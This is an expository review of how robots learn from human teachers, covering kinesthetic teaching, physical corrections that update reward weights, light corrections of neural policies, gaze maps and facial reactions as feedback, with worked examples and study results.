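Even when a person guides a robot's arm by hand, what the robot records can matter. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) asked 34 people without robotics experience to guide a humanoid robot's arm in two ways. In one, the robot recorded the whole motion. In the other, it recorded only the poses at which the person said "Record frame", and connected these keyframes with smooth curves.

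For tasks with a physical goal, such as closing a box, 16 people fully succeeded by recording the whole motion and 9 by recording keyframes. People often forgot to add keyframes to take the arm around an obstacle, and noticed only when they saw the robot hit it. For gestures such as a salute, two animation experts rated the keyframe versions closer to perfect, partly because people found it hard to move a seven-jointed arm smoothly when recording the whole motion.

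Keyframes are also easier to edit. When 22 of the participants tried to fix a slightly faulty skill by editing its keyframes, 14 succeeded. They did this last, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. Akgun and colleagues later developed a system that lets a teacher combine keyframes and continuous motion in one demonstration.

### Contact and distance

None of these comparisons shows how teaching from another room affects the results. Li and colleagues do not report putting the people who used the VR controller or spacemouse in a separate room or giving them a video link. The better policies for the drawer and the glass therefore support a method that requires the teacher to be present, but they don't show that presence itself improves teaching.

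Besides touch, hand guiding and teleoperation differ in several ways, including the software that converts the operator's movements into the robot's. In *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), one expert operator gave 50 demonstrations with each of two such programs. The policy trained on data from the new program succeeded about three times as often as the policy trained on data from an existing program that tracked only the hand's motion. Poor teleoperation software alone could therefore produce a gap of that size in a comparison between hand guiding and teleoperation.

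Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not separate the effects of touch, delay and the conversion of movements, and that pulling an arm by a handle requires the person to be there. Yao and colleagues had seven people with little or no teleoperation experience insert the battery. The participants worked up to three times as fast when guiding the robot by hand as when using leader arms. Yao and colleagues credit both the feel of the robot and sitting closer to the task, but their experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

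A leader arm with force feedback can push back on the operator's hand when the robot meets resistance, so researchers could study the effect of feeling contact separately from the effect of distance. They could test operators beside the robot and in another room, with the feedback on and off in each place, while keeping the view and the delay the same.

In *Ways to Learn a Therapist's Patient-specific Intervention*, Fong, Martinez and Tavakoli (2019) had four people play a therapist helping a patient to open a drawer, with a weak spring standing in for the patient. Each person gave five demonstrations while holding the robot attached to the drawer, and five while holding a second robot that controlled the first and passed back the forces. The robot learned to imitate both sets, but three of the four people were less consistent when using the second robot, and the average difference in consistency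 was statistically significant (p = 0.0348).

Fong and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people's hands were no longer where the task was. They also suggest that people may have found it hard to judge how far the drawer had opened because the second robot was much easier to move than the one at the drawer.

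## Correcting a robot by pushing it

A person who guides a limp robot arm by hand has to supply the whole motion. It is often less work to let the robot do the task and push it only when it makes a mistake. What the robot learns from a push depends on how its software interprets the force.

In impedance control, the most common approach, the controller acts like a spring, so the arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it fell. Someone can push the arm down, but they have to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table, because pushing does not change the robot's plan.

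This controller treats the push as a disturbance. Bajcsy and colleagues propose treating it as evidence about what the person wants. The robot can infer nothing from random pushes, because they are equally likely whatever the person prefers. But if people push to improve the task, a downward push is more likely to come from someone who wants the mug lower. The robot can then infer that preference, much as in inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations, and act on it before the current task is over.

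### From a push to a new weight

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the method in full. While the person is pushing, the robot repeats these steps:

1. It senses the force that the person applies.
2. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the points in between shift smoothly. The bent path is an estimate of the one the person would have preferred.
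3. It compares the two paths on a list of features, such as height above the table.
4. It changes the weight of each feature according to the difference.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights.

If the weights are costs, the robot looks for the path with the lowest total cost, and the rule for step 4 is

new weight = old weight − step size × (corrected feature − original feature)

Suppose the robot carries a mug at 0.60 m and someone pushes it down to 0.30 m. The step size is 0.5 and height has had a weight of 0, so the robot has been ignoring it. The new weight is

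0 − 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.15

Height now adds to the cost, so the robot carries mugs lower. If the new plan has the mug at 0.45 m and the person again pushes it to 0.30 m, the weight rises by another 0.075. Once the plan matches what the person wants, they stop pushing and the weight stops changing. (The example uses a single height, whereas the actual method adds up each feature along the whole path. Losey and colleagues also write the rule for rewards, which turns the minus sign into a plus.)

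The rule follows from a compromise. The corrected path should come out cheaper than the original, but one push should not move the weight *w* too far from its old value *w₀*. With a step size of α, the robot looks for the *w* that minimises

w × (corrected feature − original feature) + (w − w₀)² / 2α

In the example, this is −0.3w + w², which is lowest at w = 0.15. A large step size means the robot puts little trust in the weights it started with.

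The robot could skip the weights and just follow the bent path. Losey and colleagues tried this in a simulation where a person wanted a robot to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. Bending the path changed it only locally, so the person had to keep correcting it. When the robot used the weights, it replanned the whole route and avoided the laptop after four corrections. A weight can also affect other parts of the task, so if someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will move closer to a second table as well.

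The arm keeps some stiffness throughout, so the person can feel it pushing toward its planned path. This is why Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the path rather than from the arm's current position. If the plan always began wherever the person had pushed the arm, the arm would never push back, and the person could not tell whether the robot needed another correction.

### When a push changes too much

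It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm in exactly one direction. Suppose the push that lowers the mug also tips it by 18 degrees. On a scale where 0 is upright and 1 is on its side, the tilt has gone from 0 to 0.2. If tilt had a cost weight of 0.10, the rule changes it to

0.10 − 0.5 × (0.2 − 0) = 0

The robot no longer penalizes tilting the mug, so it doesn't try to keep it upright. The person only wanted the mug carried lower, but the robot has also learned to carry it in a way that can spill the coffee.

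The remedy, which Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2018, is to update one feature at a time. The robot assumes that the person meant to change only the feature that changed most. Here height changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.2, so height gets its new weight of 0.15 and tilt keeps its old one. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who kept pulling the arm towards their own body while trying to lower it. The simulated person had to correct the robot at 5.24 moments on average when it updated every feature, and at 3.56 when it updated only one.

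This is only a rule of thumb, and it fails if the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If the push had tipped the mug by 0.4, the robot would have changed only the weight for tilt, to −0.10. It would have favoured tilted mugs and learned nothing about height. The comparison also depends on how the designer scales the features.

Speech can help the robot identify which feature a person means to correct. In *QuickLAP* (2025), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues combine each physical correction with what the person says while making it. A language model picks out the features the person mentions, and the robot barely changes the weights of the others. For example, if someone said "keep it lower" while pushing the arm, the robot would leave its weight for tilt almost unchanged, however far the push tipped the mug. In simulated driving and manipulation tasks, the error in the learned reward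 was over 70% lower than with physical corrections alone. Participants in the driving task used a gaming steering wheel, so that test does not show how well people can talk while pushing a robot arm.

Both methods treat each correction separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that several pushes may belong together. If someone lowers the mug and then straightens it, the second push corrects the first and gives little evidence of a new preference.

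### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people use two versions of the same robot arm, one that learned from pushes and one that used only impedance control. None had used this robot before, but all had technical backgrounds. The robot carried a cup in three tasks and started each one with a different fault: it tilted the cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with each version, and the researchers varied which version came first.

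When the robot learned, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the robot followed the intended path more closely (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, versus 1.70 for impedance control. They did not find the learning robot easier to predict. One person said that a hard push sometimes seemed to switch the robot into another mode.

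The result shows that people can steer this kind of learning by touch, but the task was easy for the robot because it only had to adjust the weight of one feature, which the researchers had already chosen to match the fault. They also showed people the desired path beforehand, so the study could not test whether the robot would learn a preference that only the person knew.

Losey and colleagues then had 12 people compare a robot that updated every feature with one that updated a single feature at a time. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned.

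When both features were wrong, updating one feature at a time also brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle but left the height less accurate than updating everything did. One likely reason is that the robot sometimes picked the wrong feature. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how hard or how long people pushed. The researchers had told participants how each robot interpreted corrections, which a person at home might not know.

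### Pushing a neural policy

Many robots now run neural policies trained on demonstrations. These policies have no list of features whose weights a push could change, so the push has to become training data instead. Usually the person takes over the controls, performs the next part of the task and hands control back.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a lighter form of correction. (DAgger is short for Dataset Aggregation.) The person holds a handle on the end of the arm and presses a key to mark each correction. The policy keeps running, and the arm gives way slightly when pushed. Its stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons moves it about 1 cm. The computer records the policy's command, the person's adjustment and the contact force.

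A second, much smaller network learns to predict the adjustment. When the robot works alone, it adds this prediction to the original policy's command:

final command = original command + learned adjustment

The small network also receives force readings, which the original policy lacks, and predicts how hard the robot should press. Its training data include moments when the person made no correction, so it also learns when to leave the policy's actions unchanged.

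Xu and colleagues started with policies trained on 150 demonstrations, then collected 50 episodes of corrections for each of two tasks: tipping up books lying flat on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. For comparison, they let people take over using the same handle. In this condition, the policy stopped affecting the arm and the arm went limp as soon as a correction began. They tested each policy in 20 trials.

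| Policy | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Corrected by taking over | 55% | 40% |
| Corrected by light pushes | 100% | 70% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two kinds of correction for the books. The gap for the belt, 14 successes against 8, would not be very surprising even if the two methods were equally good.

Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to smoother data. Someone who takes over can no longer feel what the policy was about to do, and rarely matches the force it was applying. The resulting jolt becomes part of the training data. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling the fingers back before the book was standing.

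How the robot learns from a push also matters. Retraining the original network on the old and new data together barely changed its success rate, and fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse. Adding force readings raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for the books and 20 for the belt over the best policy without them. Much of the improvement over the original policy therefore comes from sensing contact, not just from the light touch.

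A robot that learns feature weights changes course during the same movement, but Xu and colleagues' robot learned only after the whole session. When they updated it every ten episodes instead, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy always failed. They recommend starting with a policy that already succeeds at least 10 to 20% of the time.

*ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single fingers. A robot hand with 12 joints runs a policy trained in simulation. When a finger slips or presses wrongly, the person selects that finger on a keyboard. It goes soft, so they can move it while the policy controls the others. This avoids having to guide five fingers at once. After a few minutes of correction per object, success at turning over a block or a phone rose from 14% to 86%, and average progress towards a full turn of a screwdriver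 rose from 26.0% to 95.3%. The new policy also gained fingertip force readings, so these gains also have two causes.

A person can lightly correct a robot without touching it. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a system that lets a person use a spacemouse to add small adjustments to a running policy. Xu and colleagues did not compare their handle with such a device, so their results support light corrections over takeovers but do not show how much it helps to feel the robot.

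Neural policies can also learn the wrong lesson from a correction. *BEE* (2026) addresses this for vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn images and an instruction into robot movements. People's corrections to these models tend to be consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others. BEE keeps the robot close to the correction in the consistent directions and lets it explore in the others. This is a less strict version of updating one feature at a time, because the software does not have to pick a single direction and discard the rest.

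The timing of a correction is also informative. Xu and colleagues got the best results by giving extra weight to the data just after a correction began. Also giving extra weight to the data just before it made the policy worse, because those earlier moments mostly show the robot going wrong. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses such moments as evidence of what people dislike rather than as examples to copy. In its analysis of 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the corrected motion with the planned one was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the motion before the correction helped to predict when people would step in.

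### What a push cannot convey

A pat on a robot's arm could in principle serve as a reward. Abi Nader and colleagues cite two earlier methods that learned from similar feedback, TAMER and COACH, in which simple scores from a person gradually shaped behaviour. None of the robots described here learned from an affectionate touch. Under the method of Losey and colleagues, a pat on top of the arm would count as a request to carry the mug lower, because it is a small downward push. An accidental bump would also be treated as a request, because the method assumes that people push on purpose.

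The person pushing must also be within reach of a moving arm whose plan is wrong, and strong enough to move it. At the stiffness Xu and colleagues used, lowering the mug by 30 cm would take about 300 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kg. Their handle suits corrections of a few centimetres, and they meant it to discourage large ones. A softer arm is easier to push and gentler on people, but it follows its plan less accurately.

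Some preferences are about timing rather than direction. For example, someone may like the robot's path but want it to move more slowly near a child. Losey and colleagues note that their method would need to interpret pushes differently to learn these preferences.

The most serious limit is that the robot may have no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose its features include height and tilt but nothing about laptops, and someone pushes the mug up and around a laptop. The robot can register only the extra height, so it learns to carry mugs higher everywhere. Pushing again would reinforce this mistake. Wang and Fitzgerald cite a 2020 method by Bobu and colleagues that estimates whether the robot's current model can explain a correction. A low estimate would be a reason to learn little from the push, but the robot would still lack the missing feature.

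*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a person's explanation of what is wrong to revise the robot's list of features. A language model can add a feature, broaden one that is too specific or remove one that is irrelevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters.

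## Learning from a person's gaze, pointing and facial reactions

A person has to be within reach of a robot to push it, but they can also give it information without touching it. Looking or pointing at a mug shows the robot which object matters, and wincing when the gripper knocks the mug over shows that the robot is doing badly. Gaze and pointing resemble stimulus enhancement because they single out an object and leave the robot to work out what to do with it, while a facial reaction is closer to a reward.

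### How a gaze map enters training

People often look at an object just before they reach for it. A policy trained only on images and actions has no record of where the person looked, so it must infer which part of each image mattered. If every demonstration of picking up a mug had a red cloth beside the mug, the policy may learn to guide the robot by the cloth's position instead of the mug's.

An eye tracker records gaze as a series of points on an image. Software blurs each point into a spot and adds up the spots over a short period to make a heatmap of where the person looked.

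Some systems use the heatmap to change the policy's input, for example by cropping the image around the gaze point or blurring everything else. These systems often still need a gaze point when the robot works alone, so a second network has to predict where a person would look.

Other systems leave the images alone and add a term to the training loss. A vision-language-action model divides each image into patches, for example a grid of 16 by 16, and spreads its attention over them. The more attention a patch gets, the more it can influence the robot's movements. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, train the model to minimise

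loss = action error + λ × Σ G_j × ln(G_j / S_j)

Here *G_j* is the share of the person's gaze that fell on patch *j*, and *S_j* is the share of attention the model gives that patch when it interprets the instruction. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gaze and attention distributions, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an image has only four patches. The person's gaze is 70% on the patch with the mug and 10% on each of the others, while the model spreads its attention evenly, with 25% on each. The sum is

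0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.45

If the model moves 60% of its attention to the mug and splits the rest evenly, the sum falls to about 0.02. With λ at 0.001, the value that worked best, this influences the model only very slightly. After training, the robot needs neither an eye tracker nor a gaze predictor.

### Predicted gaze and recorded gaze

Pani and Yang trained on predicted gaze because robot datasets rarely include eye tracking. They used a network that predicts from short video clips where a person would look. To check the predictions, they tracked the eyes of people watching videos of the simulated tasks. They compared the 32 image patches that people looked at most with the 32 that the network ranked highest. The overlap, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, was 68.6%.

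Across four groups of simulated tasks, the extra loss term raised average success from 82.0% to 90.8%. On a physical robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for putting a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for doing the same with several cups.

The benefit was uneven. In one group of tasks, the robot had to pick up a bowl from ten different places, and average success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Two of the ten places accounted for more than 80% of that gain, and success fell in two others. Gaze may help most where the model would otherwise attend to the wrong part of the scene.

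The content of the gaze map mattered. When Pani and Yang replaced it with one that gave every patch equal weight, success on the same ten tasks dropped to 57.1%, far below the model trained without gaze. A different gaze predictor that looks at single frames instead of clips gave almost no benefit (86.3% success). Blurring the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze point reduced success to 78.5%, possibly because the robot could no longer clearly see the surroundings it needed to judge positions.

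*GazeAct*, a follow-up from the same group (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), used real eye movements. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen, and an eye tracker sampled their gaze 300 times a second. The operators produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and putting a pill in a case. They saw one of three camera views at a time, so software calculated where each gaze point would fall in the other two. When it could not find a reliable match, it used the centre of the image as the gaze point.

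Gaze raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6% across 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task for each policy. Every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points. Pani and colleagues also compared recorded gaze with other attention targets on six of the tasks.

| Attention target during training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Every patch equally | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
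| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The predictions came from the same network that the earlier study used. They gave a little over half the benefit of recorded gaze, so people's real eye movements contain useful information that the network misses. A laboratory without an eye tracker can still get much of the improvement from existing recordings.

The operators looked at a screen rather than directly at the robot's workspace, so the same set-up could in principle run over a network. In a further test in simulation, people watched demonstrations on a display without controlling the robot, and training on their gaze raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%.

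### The device changes where people look

The equipment a teacher uses can change where the teacher looks, and therefore how useful the resulting gaze map is. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight people did this with their bare hands, with a handheld robot gripper, with a pair of leader arms that they used directly on the objects, and with leader-follower control, in which a second pair of arms copies the first. Another eight used their bare hands in all three of their conditions, but in two of them wore a headset that showed the scene through a camera, either from their own viewpoint or from above.

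For each attempt, the researchers calculated whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the relevant object or to the hand or gripper. Gaze was closer to the object significantly less often with leader-follower control than with bare hands, both when people picked things up and when they put them down. In the headset group, people looked more towards the hand with the view from above than with the first-person view.

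Ishida and colleagues suggest that operators using leader-follower control have to watch the gripper because they cannot feel where it is. Telling people to look at the object shifted their gaze back towards it with every device, but also increased workload in the headset group.

The leader-follower control device changed people's natural gaze, even though they were in the same room as the robot and could see it directly.

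The choice of device had a large effect on how often the robot succeeded. The researchers trained a separate gaze predictor on the eye movements from each device, then applied each predictor to the same leader-follower demonstrations. While training the policy, they kept the image clear around the predicted gaze point and covered it increasingly with a pattern as the distance from that point grew. The table shows how many of 16 trials succeeded.

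| Source of the gaze data | Picking up | Putting down | Picking up, with distracting objects | Putting down, with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Handheld gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Leader arms | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader-follower | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With 16 trials, a gap of two or three successes means little, but the gap between bare hands and leader-follower control is far too large to be chance. Gaze data recorded during bare-handed demonstrations was especially useful when distracting objects lay on the table. The policy did much worse with gaze data from leader-follower control than with no gaze data.

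This seems to conflict with the results of Pani and colleagues, who also recorded gaze during teleoperation with leader and follower arms and found that it helped on every task. The difference most likely comes from how gaze was used in training. Covering the image outside the area the operator was looking at can hide the cup if the operator was watching the gripper. A small loss term based on gaze leaves the cup visible and doesn't force the model to rely on gaze. When Pani and colleagues made this term 10,000 times stronger, success fell to 38.0%, below the 59.5% achieved without gaze. Their operators could also switch to a camera on the robot's wrist, where the gripper and the object it is about to grasp appear close together.

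### Pointing

None of these gaze experiments tested pointing, although a pointing gesture could supply the same kind of map. Pointing has the advantage of being deliberate, so someone who points at a mug nearly always means the mug, whereas people's eyes wander to things like the clock or the gripper.

Pointing is hard for a robot to interpret because it has to estimate the direction of the person's arm and extend that line until it meets an object. From 2 metres away, an error of 5 degrees moves the end of the line by about 17 cm, which is enough for the robot to select the wrong mug on a crowded table.

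To interpret ordinary pointing, the robot has to know where the person is in relation to the objects, so pointing depends on a shared space more than gaze does. A remote teacher can easily click on an object such as a mug in the camera image instead, which gives its position to within a few pixels.

### Reading rewards from faces

A robot can learn from a person's gaze where to look, but not whether it has done well. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot could learn this from facial reactions. These are a form of implicit feedback, which reveals a person's judgement without being meant as instruction.

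Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated bus drive around an 8 by 8 grid. The bus received a reward of +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. Each person started with $12 in poker chips and gained or lost a dollar for every point, so the researchers could reasonably assume that people wanted what the reward function specified. The participants knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions, and nobody asked them to teach. The bus switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so that people saw it do well and badly.

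The researchers first tested whether a person could infer the rewards from the videos. The six judges were the paper's authors. Each watched one episode per participant, with the objects disguised as coloured shapes, and ranked the three kinds of object by how the participant seemed to react.

They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The judges averaged 0.209, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best judge scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one who clearly beat chance after the researchers corrected for testing six people. One judge scored −0.176. The faces therefore contained some information about the rewards, but most of the judges found it hard to extract.

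Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to do the same job. Existing software measured facial muscle movements and head position in each video frame, and the network used a short series of these measurements to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could later apply it to a different task.

### Combining several reactions

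A single reaction is weak evidence, so Cui and colleagues combined many. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. The robot starts by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it multiplies the probability of each assignment by the probability that the network gives to the reward in question, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(reward under this assignment, given the reaction)

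Suppose the bus picks up a passenger and the network, using only the person's face as input, gives a probability of 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The probability of each assignment in which passengers are worth +6 is then multiplied by 0.5, those in which they are worth −1 by 0.3, and those in which they are worth −5 by 0.2. Next, the bus hits a parked car. The person's reaction is clearly negative, but the network cannot distinguish −1 from −5, so it gives 0.4 to each of them and 0.2 to +6.

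| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the passenger | After the parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 16.7% | 25% | 28.6% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 16.7% | 25% | 28.6% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 16.7% | 15% | 17.1% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 16.7% | 10% | 11.4% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 16.7% | 15% | 8.6% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 16.7% | 10% | 5.7% |

For the top row, the last step is 25% × 0.4 = 10%. The six products add up to 35%, and 10 / 35 is 28.6%.

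Two reactions have raised the probability that passengers are the best target from 33% to 57%, but the robot still cannot tell which obstacle is worse. The real network had the same problem, because people's reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked very similar. When Cui and colleagues started the robot with various mistaken beliefs, it had the most trouble recovering when it had the right value for passengers but had swapped the values of the two obstacles.

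The calculation treats every reaction as separate evidence. If someone frowns throughout because they have a headache, the robot will count each frown separately, even though they all have the same cause.

### How well the learned model worked

Cui and colleagues tested the network in three ways. First, they kept one episode from each participant out of the training data and tested the network on those episodes. The network ranked the rewards better than chance (p = 0.0024), but it had already learned from the same people's faces in other episodes.

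In the second test, the bus learned during the session from people who were new to the network. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the test at home with ten unpaid friends. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus did better than one that moved at random. In seven, it ended with the most probability on assignments that lead to the best behaviour.

For the third test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for any other object. The researchers adapted the network to score how positive the person's reaction looked at each moment. They averaged the scores over each movement and then across participants, and used the results to rank the eight movements. The ranking matched the true rewards fairly well (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

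This result suggests that a model of faces can carry over from a computer game to a physical task. However, the robot repeated movements that the researchers had programmed, so it did not learn to sort. The ranking also pooled the reactions of 14 people, whereas a household robot may have only one or two faces to learn from. The network had already trained on these participants' faces, and the test with new people used the original game. None of the three tests combined a new person with a new task.

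### Delay, smiles and differences between people

In Cui and colleagues' recordings, frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event that seemed to cause them. In that time a robot might put down a mug and start reaching for a plate. If it linked a frown about the mug to its current action, it would wrongly learn that reaching for the plate was a mistake. Some reactions also began before an event, because people could see a collision coming. The researchers therefore gave the network a window of time instead of a single frame, and the window that worked best started at the event.

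Smiles were among the most common reactions, but they did not clearly follow good or bad events. People smile from pleasure, frustration or amusement. For example, a bus driving into a parked car can be funny even when it costs $5. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, which would have misled a robot here.

A person may also be reacting to something the robot did not do. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, describes an online study in which people played a version of Space Invaders alongside a software agent. One player suddenly looked confused and upset because an alien had hit her ship and she had lost a life for the first time, though the agent had done nothing wrong. Across the study, people's faces and gaze still predicted fairly well which of the agent's behaviours they preferred, but a robot would need to track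 the state of the game to discard reactions like this one.

Candon told AIhub that reactions vary between people and cultures, which makes it hard to know which expressions mean approval. The bus experiments cannot show how large the cultural differences are, since the participants were mostly students in one university department, aged 18 to 28. Cui and colleagues warn that their model may work less well for groups missing from its training data, and suggest training it further on the person who will use the robot.

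More recent work supports this advice. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) built a camera that hangs from a person's neck and films their chin from below. One network reconstructs the whole face from this view, and another uses the reconstruction to detect when the person has seen a robot make a mistake. The system did better than standard software using ordinary video, and it generalised especially well to new data from people in its training data.

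Even a model trained on one person may go out of date. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) cites studies in which people's reactions changed as they spent more time with a robot and as it repeated its errors. A person who gasps the first time a robot drops a spoon may barely look up the fifth time, although the error is just as bad.

### Combining reactions with deliberate feedback

These problems led Candon to stop relying on implicit feedback alone. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) proposes combining it with explicit feedback, such as ratings and demonstrations, because each can make up for a weakness in the other. A "bad job" button is easy to interpret, but people forget to press it. When Candon's group had people play the game beside a small humanoid robot, the players gave little feedback because they were busy playing. Reactions take no effort from the person, although they are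 harder to interpret.

The first version of the combined system does not read faces. Candon told AIhub that the person makes a pizza with a robot and can press buttons to rate it, while the robot treats the person's own actions as implicit feedback. For example, someone who pushes aside an ingredient the robot has just handed them probably did not want it yet. When the interview appeared in July 2025, the group was planning to add facial reactions and gestures. Candon also suggested that a reaction might be a good moment to ask for explicit feedback.

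Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that uses people's reactions to detect a robot's errors. Cameras track the person's facial movements, and a language model checks whether what they say might be a response to an error. If more than half of a four-second period looks like such a response, and the robot was moving at the time or shortly before, the robot stops and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says that all is well, the system becomes less sensitive for a while. People can also report an error at any time.

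The researchers compared this robot with one that relied on people to report its errors. Fourteen people used each version to build a bench from pipes and to pack objects into boxes, and the robot made planned mistakes in both tasks. The table shows the average time between an error and its detection.

| Task | Robot that waited for reports | Robot that read reactions: errors people reported | Robot that read reactions: errors it noticed |
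|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 11.2 s | 9.8 s | 7.7 s |
| Packing | 6.7 s | 4.0 s | 5.4 s |

The robot that read reactions detected every error, some from people's reactions (38.5% in the building task and 53.8% in the packing task) and the rest from people's reports. The software for reading faces also worked for an activity it was not trained on, since its training data came from people doing a different assembly task.

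However, reading faces explains only part of the improvement. In the packing task, the errors the robot noticed took slightly longer to detect than those people reported, though the difference could be due to chance. People who used this robot reported errors sooner than people who used the other robot, perhaps because its questions made them feel it would listen. A robot that asked now and then without reading faces might achieve some of the same effect. The figures for detected errors also leave out the times when the robot stopped to ask and nothing was wrong, although participants said they did not mind these questions.

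The system picked up some feedback that people would have kept to themselves. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error, so they had not planned to report it. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake.

Stiber and colleagues' robot did not learn from any of this. It apologised and carried out a recovery that the researchers had programmed, and it would have made the same mistake again. The researchers suggest using people's answers to improve the detector over time. To improve the policy as well, the robot would have to work out which of its actions caused the error and what it should have done. A frown doesn't show either of these, but one participant provided this information by saying which box the object should have gone in.

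### A camera on the person, or a shared room

A robot can read a person's face through a camera without being in the same room. The people watching the simulated bus saw it in a game on a screen, and Candon's first study recorded players over the internet. A connection delay would postpone people's reactions, but software could correct for this by recording when each frame appeared on the viewer's screen.

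Facial reactions may even be easier to interpret when the person is teaching remotely. Cui and colleagues point out that their participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to attend to. Someone in a kitchen also reacts to things like the radio and the children, so the robot has to work out what caused a frown. In the building task, people were often looking at the bench rather than the robot, which may be why detecting errors took longer than in the packing task.

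Sharing a room could still help if people react more strongly to a robot beside them. This is plausible because the 2023 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found an advantage for physical robots in observable behaviour. None of these studies compared the same person's reactions to the same mistake in the room and on a screen.

People may also change their reactions once they know the robot is learning from them. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately pull faces to manipulate a robot, such as one trying to move through a busy hospital without getting in people's way. Even a well-meaning owner might start to exaggerate their smiles and frowns. This would make their feedback easier to read, but giving it would now take effort, and a button would be more reliable.

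## What the teacher learns from watching the robot

People also read a robot's reactions. If it turns its head towards the wrong mug or pauses before reaching, the teacher gets a clue about what it has understood. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal call a learner transparent when it reveals its internal state, and suggest gesture, gaze and hesitation as intuitive ways to do so. A teacher who notices these signals can adjust the next demonstration.

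### How a robot's response changes the next demonstration

In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), 59 adults with little or no experience of robots taught eight everyday actions to a humanoid robot across a table. The movement mattered for half of the actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, while only the object's final position mattered for the rest, such as hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. People could repeat the demonstration as often as they liked. The table shows how many demonstrations they gave per action.

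| What mattered | Robot copied the whole movement | Robot took a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The movement | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| The final position | 1.6 | 2.3 |

(Vollmer and colleagues report the 3.0 directly. The other three values follow from their overall averages.)

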